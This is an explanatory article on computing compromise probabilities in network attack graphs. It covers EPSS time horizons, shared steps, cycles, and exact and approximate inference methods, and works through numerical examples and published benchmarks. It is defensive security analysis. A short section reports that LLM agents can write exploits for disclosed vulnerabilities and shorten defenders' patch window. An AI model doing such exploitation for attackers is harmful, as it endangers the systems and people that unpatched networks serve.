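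This has the same form as noisy-OR, with months in place of attack routes. If a flaw has a constant score of 0.05, the probability that nobody exploits it in twelve periods is 0.95<sup>12</sup> = 0.54, so LEV is 0.46. A flaw whose score stays low can therefore have a nearly even chance of being exploited over a year. NIST asked companies with exploitation data to help test the metric because its margin of error was unknown.

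The formula assumes that each month is independent of the others, which may be badly wrong. Suppose a score of 0.05 means that 5% of such flaws attract attackers every month and the other 95% never do. The probability after a year is then still 0.05. The true figure for a typical flaw probably lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.46. Using the actual scores helps, since they should rise for the flaws that attract attackers and fall for the rest.

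A similar problem arises inside the graph, where the steps of a route have to share a time horizon. Suppose that an attacker needs two exploits in sequence, and each has a 0.05 chance of success in any one month. There are at least three ways to calculate the attacker's chance over a year:

- Convert each exploit to a yearly figure of 0.46 and multiply. The result is 0.21, but this ignores the fact that the second step can't begin until the first has succeeded.
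- Multiply the monthly figures to get 0.0025, then compound that over twelve months. The result is 0.03, which assumes that an attacker who completes only the first step loses the foothold at the end of the month.
- Let the attacker keep the foothold and complete at most one step a month. The attacker then needs at least two successes in twelve months, which has a probability of 0.12.

The third calculation fits the monotonicity assumption best, but it can't be done with a static attack graph, which doesn't represent time. An analyst who wants a probability for the year should at least make sure that every probability in the graph covers a year. Mixing a 30-day EPSS score with a guess about what employees will do "eventually" gives a result that doesn't apply to any definite period.

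### From exploitation somewhere to success here

Even with the right time horizon, EPSS would estimate the chance that someone, somewhere, will try to exploit a flaw, but the graph requires the chance that the exploit works on a particular machine when an attacker who meets the preconditions tries it.

A flaw's EPSS score can be much lower or higher than the probability that its exploit succeeds when tried. A flaw in an obscure product may score 0.01 because few attackers care about the product, even though the exploit works nearly every time. An attacker targeting this company won't be deterred by the product's obscurity. A flaw that criminals try on every machine on the internet may score 0.95 even though the exploit fails on a well-configured server.

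*CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025), a simulation of a contest between an attacker and a defender, uses forecasts such as EPSS to estimate financial risk. It multiplies an asset's business value by the fraction of that value an exploit would destroy and by the likelihood of exploitation. For a database worth $1 million, a fraction of 0.5 and an EPSS score of 0.05, the risk would be $25,000. This calculation treats the probability of an attack somewhere in the world as the probability of an attack on this database.

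If the error were the same factor for every flaw, it would cancel out when Jiang and colleagues rank patches by risk reduced per unit of cost. It wouldn't cancel out in an attack graph. If every exploit probability is ten times too low, the computed probability of a one-step route is ten times too low, and that of a three-step route is a thousand times too low. A defender relying on the graph would then pay too little attention to long routes.

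To convert an EPSS score into an exploit probability, an analyst could split the latter into two factors:

Pr(step succeeds) = Pr(attacker has a working exploit) × Pr(exploit works on this machine)

EPSS, compounded over the chosen period, could stand in for the first factor. For example, with a yearly figure of 0.46 and an exploit that works on 80% of such machines, the step would succeed with probability 0.37. Anyone who does this has to assume that:

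- attackers use the flaw somewhere if and only if this attacker has an exploit for it
- the security companies' sensors notice when that happens
- successive months are independent, or the analyst has corrected for their dependence
- somebody has measured or can reasonably guess how reliable the exploit is on this machine

The first assumption is the weakest. A capable attacker can write an exploit that nobody else has used, so the resulting probability is too low for that attacker. It would better suit an attacker who relies on tools others have released.

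An analyst could instead use EPSS to estimate whether anyone will attempt an attack, rather than whether the exploit will succeed. The score would fit well in the attack action nodes of Xie and colleagues, which represent whether somebody is carrying out a particular attack. The analyst would still have to scale it down, because EPSS covers attempts anywhere, not just on this network. If the starting node is fixed at 1, the model already assumes that the attacker tries every route, so a forecast of attempts would be irrelevant.

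### How AI changes the time to exploitation

A defender usually has some time to patch a flaw between its disclosure and the first attacks on it. If a company takes 30 days to install a patch and a working exploit appears after five, the company is exposed for 25 days. AI can shorten the time before attacks begin by writing exploits from the public description of a flaw. As early as 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues showed in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that an agent running on GPT-4 could exploit 13 of 15 known flaws when it had their descriptions, but only one without them.

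Data from real attacks also suggest that defenders have less time. The security company VulnCheck reported in January 2026 that 29% of the flaws it first recorded as exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were published, up from 24% the year before. But these figures don't show how much of the change is due to AI. Attacks that start before publication are also a different problem, because faster patching wouldn't stop them.

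A change of this kind would not affect the result of any of the three CVSS recipes, because the metrics they use describe the flaw and not the attackers' tools. CVSS version 2 has an optional adjustment for the availability of exploits, but it lowers the overall score by at most 15%, and Poolsappasit and colleagues leave it out of their formula. EPSS scores change daily and can reflect such a change, but only after exploit code or attacks appear in the EPSS data.

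AI could also make the complexity scale out of date. In version 3.1, high complexity means that the attack takes preparation or extra knowledge, and Homer and colleagues' 0.2 reflects how few attackers would manage it. If an AI agent can supply the knowledge and do the preparation, that probability should move closer to the 0.9 for low-complexity attacks. In the three-subnet network, raising the Apache exploit from 0.2 to 0.9 would increase the probability that the database is compromised from 0.47 to 0.58.

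## How are shared steps and circular routes counted correctly?

Routes through a network usually overlap. Several routes to a database may start with the same exploit, and some lead back to a machine the attacker already controls. A calculation that ignores this counts the same attacker more than once.

Matthews and colleagues distinguish cycles from loops. A cycle follows the arrows back to its starting node. A loop is a closed route only if one ignores the direction of the arrows. The three-subnet network has both. An attacker on a workstation can go on to the web server, and either machine gives access to the database server. These three arrows form a loop rather than a cycle because nothing leads back from the database server. The cycle starts when a malicious page in an employee's browser gives the attacker the workstation. From there the attacker can get into the web server and infect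 the company's site, which puts a malicious page in an employee's browser again.

A Bayesian network can contain loops, where routes split and later rejoin, but not cycles, where a route leads back to an earlier step. Loops therefore only require careful arithmetic, but cycles need a separate method. Attack graphs generated by MulVAL routinely contain both.

### Counting a shared step once

Homer and colleagues show the danger with a small example. An attacker needs one exploit to gain a first privilege, and can then use any of five others to gain a second. Each exploit succeeds with probability 0.5. All five fail with probability 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03, so an attacker who holds the first privilege gains the second with probability 0.97. The attacker gains the first with probability 0.5, so the overall probability of gaining the second is 0.5 × 0.97, or about 0.48.

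The five routes are not independent, because they all begin with the same exploit and fail together if it fails. Each route consists of two exploits and succeeds with probability 0.25, so treating the routes as independent would give 1 − 0.75<sup>5</sup> = 0.76. This is far too high, because it in effect gives the attacker five separate tries at the shared exploit.

The same mistake also occurs when an analyst computes each node's marginal probability from those of its parents as if the parents were independent. A node's marginal probability is its probability regardless of what happens at other nodes. In the four-node example, the attacker gets root access through B with probability 0.595 × 0.65 = 0.387 and through C with probability 0.49. Treating these routes as independent gives 1 − 0.613 × 0.51 = 0.687, but the correct figure is 0.606. The routes are dependent because both require an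 attacker to be present, which has a prior probability of 0.7. With a prior of 1, both calculations give 0.866, because a shared step that is certain to occur doesn't make the routes dependent.

Multiplying marginals overstates the attacker's chances at an OR node and understates them at an AND node. Suppose an exploit requires two privileges, and a single earlier step with probability 0.5 yields both. The attacker meets the preconditions with probability 0.5, but multiplying the marginals gives 0.25. A large graph contains both kinds of node, so the errors may partly cancel, and it is hard to predict whether the final probability will be too high or too low.

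### Conditioning on the shared steps

To account for a shared step, the analyst calculates the remaining probabilities twice, once assuming the step succeeded and once assuming it failed, then averages the two results, weighting each by the probability of its case. Within each case, the remaining parts of the routes are independent. The hand calculation for the three-subnet network used this method, with a compromised and an uncompromised web server as the two cases.

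Homer and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. They call a privilege a branch node if more than one attack step leads on from it, because routes can only share a step and then separate at such a node. To combine the parents of a node, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each parent, list the branch nodes that lie on at least one route to it.
2. Collect the branch nodes that appear on the lists of two or more parents. Call this set *D*.
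3. For each combination of true and false values in *D*, compute the probability of each parent separately and multiply the results.
4. Weight each product by the probability of that combination, and add them up.

As a formula, for a set of nodes *N*:

Pr(*N*) = Σ<sub>D</sub> Pr(*D*) × ∏<sub>n in N</sub> Pr(*n* | *D*)

For an OR node, the algorithm uses the formula to compute the probability that every parent is false, then subtracts the result from 1. In the example with five alternatives, *D* contains only the first privilege. If the attacker has that privilege, the probability that all five exploits fail is 0.03125. Otherwise they are certain to fail. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.03125 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.516, so the probability that the attacker gains the second privilege is 0.484.

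The probability of a combination in *D* may also involve shared steps further back. In that case, the algorithm applies the same procedure to *D* and stores intermediate results to avoid computing them twice. For each node, it also keeps a list of the branch nodes that lie on every route to that node. If one of these is false, the node must be false too, and no further calculation is needed.

This method is exact, but the number of combinations doubles with every branch node in *D*. Ten shared branch nodes give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. The algorithm is simpler than a general solver for Bayesian networks because it leaves out evidence such as alerts, so it can only give the probabilities that hold before any such evidence arrives.

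### What a cycle does to the equations

Suppose an attacker can break into machine X directly with probability 0.3, or from machine Y with probability 0.5. The attacker can break into Y directly with probability 0.2, or from X with probability 0.5. The four exploits are independent.

The attacker fails to get X only if both the direct exploit and the route through Y fail. The probability of that is 0.7 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.63, so X is compromised with probability 0.37. For Y, the same reasoning gives 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.32. The route from X to Y and back to X doesn't add to X's probability, because an attacker who takes it already had X.

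An analyst who writes down the usual equations for the marginals gets a different result:

Pr(X) = 1 − 0.7 × (1 − 0.5 × Pr(Y))

Pr(Y) = 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × Pr(X))

The solution is 0.43 for X and 0.37 for Y. Both are too high because some of X's probability passes to Y and returns to X as if it came from new attackers.

This error can be large. Suppose that an outsider can break into each of two machines directly with probability 0.01, and that whoever controls one machine can always log in to the other. The correct probability that each machine is compromised is 1 − 0.99<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.02, but the only solution of the marginal equations is 1, which would mean that both are certain to be compromised.

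### Why deleting an arrow can lose attackers

The simplest remedy is to break the cycle by removing an arrow. Poolsappasit and colleagues disregard cycles on the grounds that an attacker never loses a privilege and so has no reason to go back for it (monotonicity). That is true of each attacker, but different attackers enter a cycle at different points, so the analyst can't use monotonicity to decide which arrow to remove. Removing the arrow from Y to X lowers the probability for X from 0.37 to 0.30, and removing the arrow from X to Y lowers the probability for Y from 0.32 to 0.20. In each case, the other probability stays correct.

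Matthews and colleagues find the same problem in the three-subnet network. The obvious arrow to remove runs from the infected company site to the malicious page in the browser, because an attacker who started by luring an employee to a malicious page gains nothing from it. But an attacker who started by breaking into the web server first reaches the employee's browser along that arrow. This attacker neither loses nor regains a privilege, so monotonicity doesn't justify deleting the arrow.

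With Singhal and Ou's numbers, deleting the arrow lowers the workstation's compromise probability only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72, because the outside lure already works so often. If staff were more careful and the outside lure worked with probability 0.1, deleting the arrow would lower the compromise probability from the correct 0.17 to 0.09, and the analyst would underestimate it by nearly half.

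Some cycles are harmless. Wang, Islam and colleagues, in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric* (2008), sort them into three kinds:

- A removable cycle is one that no attacker can enter. For example, an exploit may need a password that the attacker can only find by completing that same exploit. Every node in the cycle has a probability of zero.
- A breakable cycle has one entry point. The analyst can delete the arrow that leads back to that point, since every attacker who follows it has been there before.
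- An unbreakable cycle has several entry points, like the one between X and Y. Whichever arrow the analyst deletes, some attackers lose a genuine route.

Even a breakable cycle may be worth keeping. Matthews and colleagues point out that a newly discovered flaw can open a second entry point, making the deleted arrow a real route that the graph no longer shows. In the doctoral thesis *Machine Learning and Probabilistic Methods for Network Security Assessment*, Matthews (2022) also warns that the usual shortcut fails when a removable or breakable cycle lies inside an unbreakable one, because the inner cycle's nodes affect the rest of the larger cycle.

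### Unfolding the graph

Unfolding keeps every route by replacing each node in a cycle with several copies, one for each way of reaching it without visiting any node twice. In the two-machine example, X gets one copy for the direct attack and another for the attack through Y, and X is compromised if the attacker reaches either copy. The new graph has no cycles and gives the correct result, 0.37. If the same exploit appears on several of the unfolded routes, its copies must all succeed or fail together, or the calculation will count it more than once.

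The difficulty is that unfolding can make an attack graph much larger. In *A Sound and Practical Approach to Quantifying Security Risk in Enterprise Networks* (2009), Homer, Ou and Schmidt unfold the graph of a realistic network with nine machines, and it grows from 86 nodes to 1,720, not counting configuration facts. Matthews reports that a method by Aguessy and colleagues, which lists every route from every possible starting point, is efficient only for networks of up to 70 machines.

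Homer and colleagues get the same probabilities without building the unfolded graph. Their algorithm first finds each strongly connected component, a set of nodes in which every node can reach every other along the arrows. After computing the probabilities of all the nodes that lead into a component, it traces every route through the component that does not repeat a node. This prevents a node from raising its own probability. The algorithm conditions on the entry nodes and on any exploits that several of these routes share. It then treats the finished component as a single node in the rest of the graph.

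The algorithm still has to trace the routes, so its running time depends more on how densely the machines are connected than on how many there are. In the 2009 paper, a nine-machine network with 28 nodes in its largest cycle took 4 seconds. Another nine-machine network, based on a real control system for power grids, had 46 nodes in its largest cycle and took eight and a half minutes. When every machine could reach every other, a network of five machines took 6 seconds, seven took two and a half minutes, and eight took almost 55 minutes.

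The running times in the 2013 paper look much better. A network with 100 groups of similar machines in each subnet, and a target three subnets deep, took about 47 minutes to analyze. The model treats each group as one machine, so the real network could be much larger. But the worst case is still exponential, as the paper acknowledges, and the result for eight fully connected machines shows that this can matter even in a small network.

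### Cutting the graph afresh for each target

Wang and colleagues also delete arrows, but they delete different ones for each node whose probability they compute. They interpret a node's probability as the fraction of attackers who reach it at least once. Once an attacker has reached X, nothing they do next can change X's probability. To compute X's probability, Wang and colleagues therefore delete all the arrows that leave X, along with any nodes that become unreachable. To compute Y's, they go back to the original graph and delete the arrows that leave Y.

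In the two-machine example, this gives the correct 0.37 and 0.32. Every attacker who reaches the target is still counted, because each cut affects only attackers who have already reached it. But the analyst has to evaluate a different graph for every node, and the cut graph may contain other cycles that don't pass through the target and need further cuts.

The method does not solve the problem of shared steps. Wang and colleagues combine the parents of an OR node as if they were independent, which would give 0.76 in the example with five alternatives. Homer and colleagues criticize the method for this and say they rarely found independent routes in the attack graphs of real systems.

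### Attack graphs as logic circuits

Matthews and colleagues explain most clearly what the correct answer is in a graph with cycles. In their model, only the leaves are random, and every other node is an AND gate or an OR gate. All the gates start out false, and at each step every gate is updated using its parents' values from the previous step.

Matthews and colleagues prove that once a gate becomes true, it stays true, so the values must settle after a finite number of steps. A node's compromise probability is the chance, over all settings of the leaves, that its gate ends up true. Two gates in a cycle can't make each other true, because both start false and something outside the cycle has to make one of them true first.

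The two-machine example has four uncertain exploits, so it has 16 settings. Gate X ends up true whenever the direct exploit works, which has probability 0.3. It also ends up true if that exploit fails but the attacker breaks into Y directly and moves across, which adds 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.07, for a total of 0.37. The definition works for any attack graph, whether it has loops, cycles or both, and doesn't require deleting anything or classifying the cycles.

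Listing all the settings is impossible for a large graph because each uncertain leaf doubles their number. Matthews and colleagues therefore use a faster algorithm that traces back from each node through its parents. If a node comes up again along the way, it contributes nothing, which stops cycles from inflating the result. But the algorithm combines parents by multiplying their marginals, so it differs from the circuit model whenever uncertain steps are shared.

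Suppose that in the two-machine example the attacker must get through a gateway, with probability 0.5, before attacking either machine directly. The correct probability for X is then 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.185. Multiplying marginals gives 0.15 for the direct attack and 0.05 for the route through Y, which combine to 1 − 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.193. The method is therefore not exact when loops and cycles occur together. The error is slight here, but in the example with five alternatives the same procedure gives 0.76 instead of 0.48. The published pseudocode could also mean that a shared step contributes only to the first route that uses it. The result for five alternatives would then be 0.25, which is much too low.

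The introduction to the 2020 paper nevertheless states that the algorithm gives the same results as exact methods on graphs without cycles. But in the paper's own test on random acyclic graphs of 2 to 26 nodes, the algorithm's average error was 0.011. In the thesis, Matthews more accurately calls the technique an approximation.

Matthews and colleagues also report that the algorithm reproduced published results for two well-known networks, but neither is a hard test. In the first, an acyclic example from Wang and colleagues, the separate routes share only the attacker's starting point, which has probability 1. In the second, the three-subnet network, multiplying marginals gives 0.474 for the database and the exact calculation gives 0.466, so both round to the published 0.47. An average error of 0.011 on tiny graphs also doesn't establish that the algorithm is accurate on real networks, because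 a graph of 26 nodes can contain few of the overlapping routes found in a real network.

The algorithm is fast. Matthews and colleagues ran it on simulated attack graphs of up to 15,000 nodes. The largest took around 155 minutes in the worst case, in which every node except the leaves was part of a cycle. Cycles added at most about 75% to the running time. Variable elimination, a standard exact method, took as long on a graph of 24 nodes as the new algorithm did on one of 11,500.

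The paper equates 15,000 nodes with a network of at least 750 machines that have five vulnerabilities each, or 20 nodes per machine. Its more realistic test networks had 10 to 15 machines and produced graphs of 1,053 to 2,341 nodes, or 105 to 156 nodes per machine. At that rate, 15,000 nodes would represent only 100 to 140 machines, unless the analyst merged similar workstations.

### Following only the best route

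Reachability-graph analysis, a method from 2023, avoids the difficulty by computing a different quantity. An OR node takes the highest value among its parents instead of combining them, and an AND node takes the lowest. The method can then scale down each node's value, for example by multiplying it by an exploit probability. The calculation starts from zero and raises values until nothing changes. A cycle can never increase the value of a node on it, and the order of the updates doesn't affect the result.

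The method is fast enough for graphs of more than 130,000 nodes, but it doesn't account for an attacker who tries several routes. With the exploit probabilities as multipliers, it gives X 0.30 and Y 0.20, the values for the best single route to each. For the database in the three-subnet network, it gives 0.43, the chance of success for an attacker who tries only the most promising route. Patching the web server doesn't change that figure, although it lowers a dedicated attacker's chance from 0.47 to 0.43. The method can also overestimate the probability at AND nodes, where it uses the lowest input value. If an attacker needs two independent privileges, each with a probability of 0.5, the method gives 0.5, but the chance of having both is 0.25.

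### The methods side by side

The following table shows each method applied to the examples above. The row for Matthews and colleagues shows their fast algorithm, assuming it multiplies marginals as their text describes.

| Method | One exploit, then five | X | Y | X behind the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.185 |
| Marginal equations as they stand | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.238 |
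| Delete the arrow from Y to X, then solve exactly | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.150 |
| Unfold, then solve exactly | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.185 |
| Homer and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.185 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.193 |
| Matthews and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.193 |
| Best single route | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.150 |

Homer and colleagues argue that exact arithmetic is worthwhile even though the exploit probabilities are rough estimates, because the gap between 0.48 and 0.76 is wide enough to change a decision. They add that an analyst who trusts the calculation can trace an implausible result to a bad estimate or assumption, without wondering whether the algorithm caused it.

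Their algorithm seems the best choice for a network with small cycles. For a large, densely connected one, it may be better to return to the circuit model and draw the settings of the leaves at random. Each draw fixes which exploits work, and the computer then follows the arrows to find what the attacker reaches. Loops and cycles need no special treatment, and the remaining error comes from the limited number of draws.

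## How are the probabilities computed on large networks?

Exact calculation becomes slow when routes overlap heavily, but many attack graphs are far from the worst case. If a graph has no cycles, or the analyst has unfolded them, general-purpose algorithms for Bayesian networks can often compute every compromise probability exactly within seconds. For the remaining graphs, the analyst has to choose between a fast approximation and random sampling, and only the sampling error is known.

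### Why listing every combination fails

The most direct method is to store the joint distribution as one large table and add up the probabilities in the rows where the target is true. Muñoz-González and colleagues calculate that a graph of 40 true-or-false nodes would need a table of 8,192 gigabytes, with 2<sup>40</sup> entries of eight bytes each. Every additional node doubles the size. A program could go through the combinations without storing them, but it would have to go through more than a trillion.

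Computing these probabilities is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every Bayesian network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But on a graph without loops, the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes, as long as each node has few parents. Routes that split and rejoin make the computation difficult, so it can be impossible on a graph of 100 nodes that has many of them, yet easy on a graph of 1,000 nodes that has none.

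### Eliminating one variable at a time

Variable elimination avoids the large table by adding up early. It relies on the rule that *ab* + *ac* = *a*(*b* + *c*), which lets a program do a sum once instead of repeating it in every row. Muñoz-González and colleagues demonstrate it on their seven-node network for two servers, in which A is the attacker's own computer and G is root access to the second server. The probability of G is

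Pr(G) = Σ<sub>F</sub> p(G|F) Σ<sub>E</sub> Σ<sub>D</sub> p(F|D,E) Σ<sub>C</sub> p(E|C) Σ<sub>B</sub> Σ<sub>A</sub> p(A) p(B|A) p(C|A,B) p(D|A)

The calculation runs from right to left. Four of the tables include A, and the program multiplies them to get a table over A, B, C and D with 16 entries. It then removes A by adding each entry where A is true to the matching entry where A is false, which leaves a table of eight entries over B, C and D. The program removes B in the same way, and continues until only G is left.

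The order of elimination affects the size of the tables. The next table compares the order above with one that starts with B:

| Step | Variables if A goes first | Entries | Variables if B goes first | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 16 | A, B, C | 8 |
| 2 | B, C, D | 8 | A, C, D | 8 |
| 3 | C, D, E | 8 | C, D, E | 8 |
| 4 | D, E, F | 8 | D, E, F | 8 |
| 5 | E, F | 4 | E, F | 4 |
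| 6 | F, G | 4 | F, G | 4 |

Both orders need far fewer entries than the 128 in the full joint distribution, and the difference between them is small, but in other graphs it is enormous. Suppose an attacker can try to break into 20 separate machines directly from one starting node, and the analyst wants the probability for one of them. Eliminating the starting node first multiplies every machine's table together and produces more than two million entries, while no table needs more than four entries if the analyst eliminates the other 19 machines first.

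Finding the best order is itself NP-hard, so programs use rules of thumb to choose which node to eliminate at each step. One is to choose the node with the fewest neighbours. Another is to choose the node whose removal adds the fewest links between the remaining nodes. These rules are quick and usually give a good order, though not always the best.

Variable elimination also has the drawback of computing the probability of only one node at a time. A program has to run it 130 times to get the probabilities of all the nodes in a 130-node graph.

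### Passing messages through a tree

Belief propagation computes the probabilities of all the nodes together, but it is exact only on graphs without loops. It passes "messages" between neighbouring nodes. Each message is a pair of numbers that summarises what one side of the graph implies about a node being true or false. The algorithm can compute the message from a node to one neighbour only after it has the messages from all the node's other neighbours, so it starts at the outer ends of the graph, works inwards, and then goes back out. It multiplies the messages that arrive at a node to get that node's probability.

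In the four-node FTP example, the message from the starting node D gives B its probability of 0.595, and the message from B to A then gives 0.387, the chance of root access through B alone. Before any evidence arrives, the messages that go against the arrows have no effect, because they have the same value for "true" and "false". When evidence arrives, they update the probabilities of the earlier steps of the attack.

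All the loops in the seven-node network pass through the starting node. Giving each initial route its own copy of that node, as Muñoz-González and colleagues recommend, lets belief propagation solve the network exactly. Few real attack graphs are simple enough for this to work.

### Grouping nodes into a junction tree

The junction tree algorithm extends belief propagation to graphs with loops by grouping nodes into clusters that do form a tree. The program does the following:

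1. Choose an elimination order and note which variables would share a table at each step. Each such set becomes a cluster.
2. Link each cluster to the one that would use its result, and drop any cluster that lies entirely inside a neighbour.
3. Pass messages between the clusters. Each message is a table over the variables that two neighbouring clusters share.
4. To get the probability of a single node, take any cluster that contains it and add up the entries over the other variables.

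For the seven-node network, eliminating A first gives the clusters ABCD, CDE, DEF and FG. The message between the first two is a table over C and D. Any variable in two clusters is also in every cluster between them, which keeps the results consistent.

The amount of computation is proportional to the number of clusters times 2<sup>*s*</sup>, where *s* is the number of nodes in the largest cluster. The total size of the graph therefore matters much less than its most densely connected part. At eight bytes per entry, the probability table for a cluster of 20 nodes takes 8 megabytes, and the table for a cluster of 30 takes 8 gigabytes.

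### How the exact methods performed

In 2015, Muñoz-González and colleagues compared the junction tree with variable elimination on two kinds of artificial graph. In the random graphs, each node's parents were chosen at random from the other nodes, with a minimum of one and a maximum set at two, three or four. For each graph size and maximum, they used 20 random graphs and computed the probability of every node. The clustered graphs imitated a company's subnets, with dense groups of nodes joined by single arrows.

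On random graphs of 130 nodes with at most two parents each, the junction tree took less than a second on average, while variable elimination took almost 1,000 seconds. The largest table in the junction tree covered 14 nodes and used 0.125 megabytes, while the largest in variable elimination covered about 23 nodes and used 64 megabytes. With up to four parents per node, variable elimination ran out of memory on graphs of more than 60 nodes.

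This comparison exaggerates the junction tree's advantage. The program used a carefully chosen order for the junction tree but a random one for variable elimination, because the 2005 proposal to use variable elimination on attack graphs had not specified an order. Muñoz-González and colleagues attribute the difference in table size entirely to the ordering, so with the same order, variable elimination would need tables of about the same size. It would probably still be much slower, since it would have to start again for each of the 130 nodes.

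The clustered graphs had 100 to 1,000 nodes in groups of 10. When new evidence was added at one node, the junction tree updated every probability in less than a second, even on the largest graphs. Most of the work on these graphs goes into building the tree, which the program does only once. On the random graphs, updating took nearly as long as the first calculation, because the tree's clusters were large and most of the time went into passing messages between them. An administrator can therefore revise the probabilities faster during an attack if the network is divided into subnets with few connections between them.

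Muñoz-González and colleagues conclude that the junction tree can handle attack graphs of hundreds of nodes, which in most cases would represent corporate networks of thousands of machines. Whether so few nodes can represent so many machines depends on the graph's level of detail. They may be enough if one node represents all the similar workstations in a department. But the realistic test networks in the 2020 paper on cyclic graphs produced more than 100 nodes per machine, and at that rate a graph of 1,000 nodes covers about ten machines.

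### Ignoring the loops

Loopy belief propagation applies the message-passing procedure to a graph with loops as if the loops weren't there. The program starts with arbitrary messages, recomputes them repeatedly, and stops when the probabilities hardly change. The probabilities are approximate because the same information can go round a loop, or reach a node along two routes, and the procedure counts it as independent each time.

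In their 2016 paper, Muñoz-González and colleagues apply loopy belief propagation to a small company network in which two routes to the database can both start from an administrator's compromised computer. The method gives a probability of 0.805 that the database is compromised, while the exact value is 0.799. Its estimates for all the other nodes are correct to three decimal places.

The error can be much larger. Without evidence, only the messages along the arrows matter, so loopy belief propagation on an acyclic graph amounts to multiplying the parents' marginal probabilities. It therefore miscounts shared steps in the same way. In the example with five alternative exploits, it gives 0.76 instead of 0.48 if each exploit has its own node.

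Muñoz-González and colleagues measured the error on random graphs of 40 nodes with up to three parents each, using the junction tree to compute the correct values. Without adjustment to the messages, the root-mean-square error averaged 0.032 when every node was an OR node, 0.018 when half were AND nodes, and 0.008 when all were AND nodes. On clustered graphs of 100 nodes, the average error stayed below 0.04 in every setting. The researchers consider this accurate enough for setting priorities.

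That is reasonable when the differences are large, as between the two patches in the three-subnet network. But the average error over a whole graph can be small even when the error at one node is large, and the final target, the node that matters most, is often where the most routes meet. The error for AND nodes may also be low partly because long chains of them have tiny probabilities, so even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can be off by less than 0.01.

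Loopy belief propagation doesn't always converge, but it did in all the tests of accuracy. On graphs of 100 nodes it needed fewer than 15 rounds on average, and the error was down to about 0.05 after five. These results are weaker support for convergence than they seem, because the tests measured probabilities without evidence. Without evidence, the messages in an acyclic graph have to settle, since no information travels back against the arrows, but with evidence they can circulate. When Muñoz-González and colleagues timed the method with evidence at three nodes, it took slightly less time than without, which suggests that it settled about as quickly. A common safeguard against non-convergence is damping, which replaces each new message with a weighted average of the new and the previous one.

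The method's main advantage is speed on dense graphs. Its running time grew linearly with the number of nodes, reaching about 60 seconds for random graphs of 3,000 nodes on an ordinary laptop. The junction tree could handle only 120 nodes with up to three parents each, or 80 with up to four, before a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory ran out. On random graphs of fewer than 100 nodes, though, the junction tree was faster as well as exact. On clustered graphs, the junction tree was faster for the initial calculation up to about 500 nodes, and much faster for updates after evidence at every size tested, up to 1,000 nodes.

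One compromise between the two methods is a region-based approximation, which passes messages between groups of nodes instead of single nodes. Larger groups can account for more of the dependence between routes, but they require more computation. Cheng, Kwiat and colleagues (2017) compare this approximation with exact calculation in *Attack Graph Based Network Risk Assessment*.

### Estimating by random draws

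Sampling methods simulate many attacks and count how often the attacker reaches each node. The simplest version, already suggested for dense graphs with cycles, sets the leaves at random. If the attacker reaches a node in 470 of 1,000 simulated attacks, the node's estimated probability of compromise is 0.47.

The standard error of the estimate is √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*N*), where *P* is the node's probability and *N* is the number of draws. For the database in the three-subnet network, 2,500 draws give a standard error of 0.01. The number of draws needed for a given error doesn't depend on the size of the network, although each draw takes longer on a larger one. Small probabilities need more draws to reach the same relative precision. If the attacker reaches a target only once in 1,000 attempts, 2,500 draws will contain about two or three successes, and it takes about 100,000 draws to reduce the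 standard error to a tenth of the true value.

Evidence makes sampling more difficult. Matthews and colleagues compare three ways of including it in their 2021 paper:

- Rejection sampling, which they call probabilistic logic sampling, discards every simulated attack that doesn't match the evidence. If the evidence had a probability of 0.01, keeping 2,500 draws takes about 250,000.
- Likelihood weighting sets the evidence nodes to their observed values and draws only the others. Each draw then gets a weight equal to the probability that the evidence would have occurred in that situation.
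- Backward simulation starts at the evidence and draws the states of its parents according to how well they would explain it. It works back from there, then draws the remaining nodes in the forward direction. The cost of the backward steps grows exponentially with the number of parents.

In the four-node example, suppose the administrator learns that the attacker has achieved C. Likelihood weighting sets C to true in every draw. A draw with an attacker present gets a weight of 0.70, the probability of the exploit from D to C, and a draw without one gets a weight of zero. The weighted share of draws in which B is true approaches 0.85, the correct posterior probability. About 70% of the draws contribute to the result, while rejection sampling would keep 49%.

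Matthews and colleagues first tested the three methods on a 200-node attack graph of a small company network, averaging over 30 runs. Rejection sampling was the slowest even with one evidence node, took a long time with three, and didn't finish in time with more than three. The other two converged at similar rates, though likelihood weighting was slightly faster with more evidence.

Matthews and colleagues then ran the two better methods on graphs of 100 to 1,500 nodes until the error per node was 0.02, and on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes until it was 0.04. Backward simulation did best with a single evidence node, but on the largest graphs likelihood weighting was faster at every level of evidence. They recommend likelihood weighting for most purposes, partly because it is also easier to program, and would use rejection sampling only if evidence is rare. An error of 0.02 or 0.04 is acceptable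 for a machine with an even chance of compromise, but it is too large to be of much use for a well-defended machine whose true probability is 0.01.

The advantage of likelihood weighting also depends on how the analyst draws the graph. If only the leaves are random, the states of a node's parents determine its value, so evidence at that node gives every draw a weight of 0 or 1. In the example, C would be true only if there were an attacker and the leaf for the exploit were true. Likelihood weighting would then waste the same 51% of draws as rejection sampling. If an analyst expects evidence about particular exploits or privileges, it is therefore better to leave the probabilities at those nodes than to move them to the leaves. The published timings don't separate evidence at leaves from evidence at other nodes.

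### How realistic the test graphs are

Most of these speed tests used synthetic graphs. In 2016 Muñoz-González and colleagues knew of no public collection of attack graphs from real systems, and they couldn't determine a typical structure from the published examples. Their random graphs limit the number of arrows into each node but include nothing like a central login server that many routes share. Such a server could produce larger clusters than those in the tests. It could also make the probabilities easier to compute if most routes have to pass through it and the rest of the network falls into separate parts.

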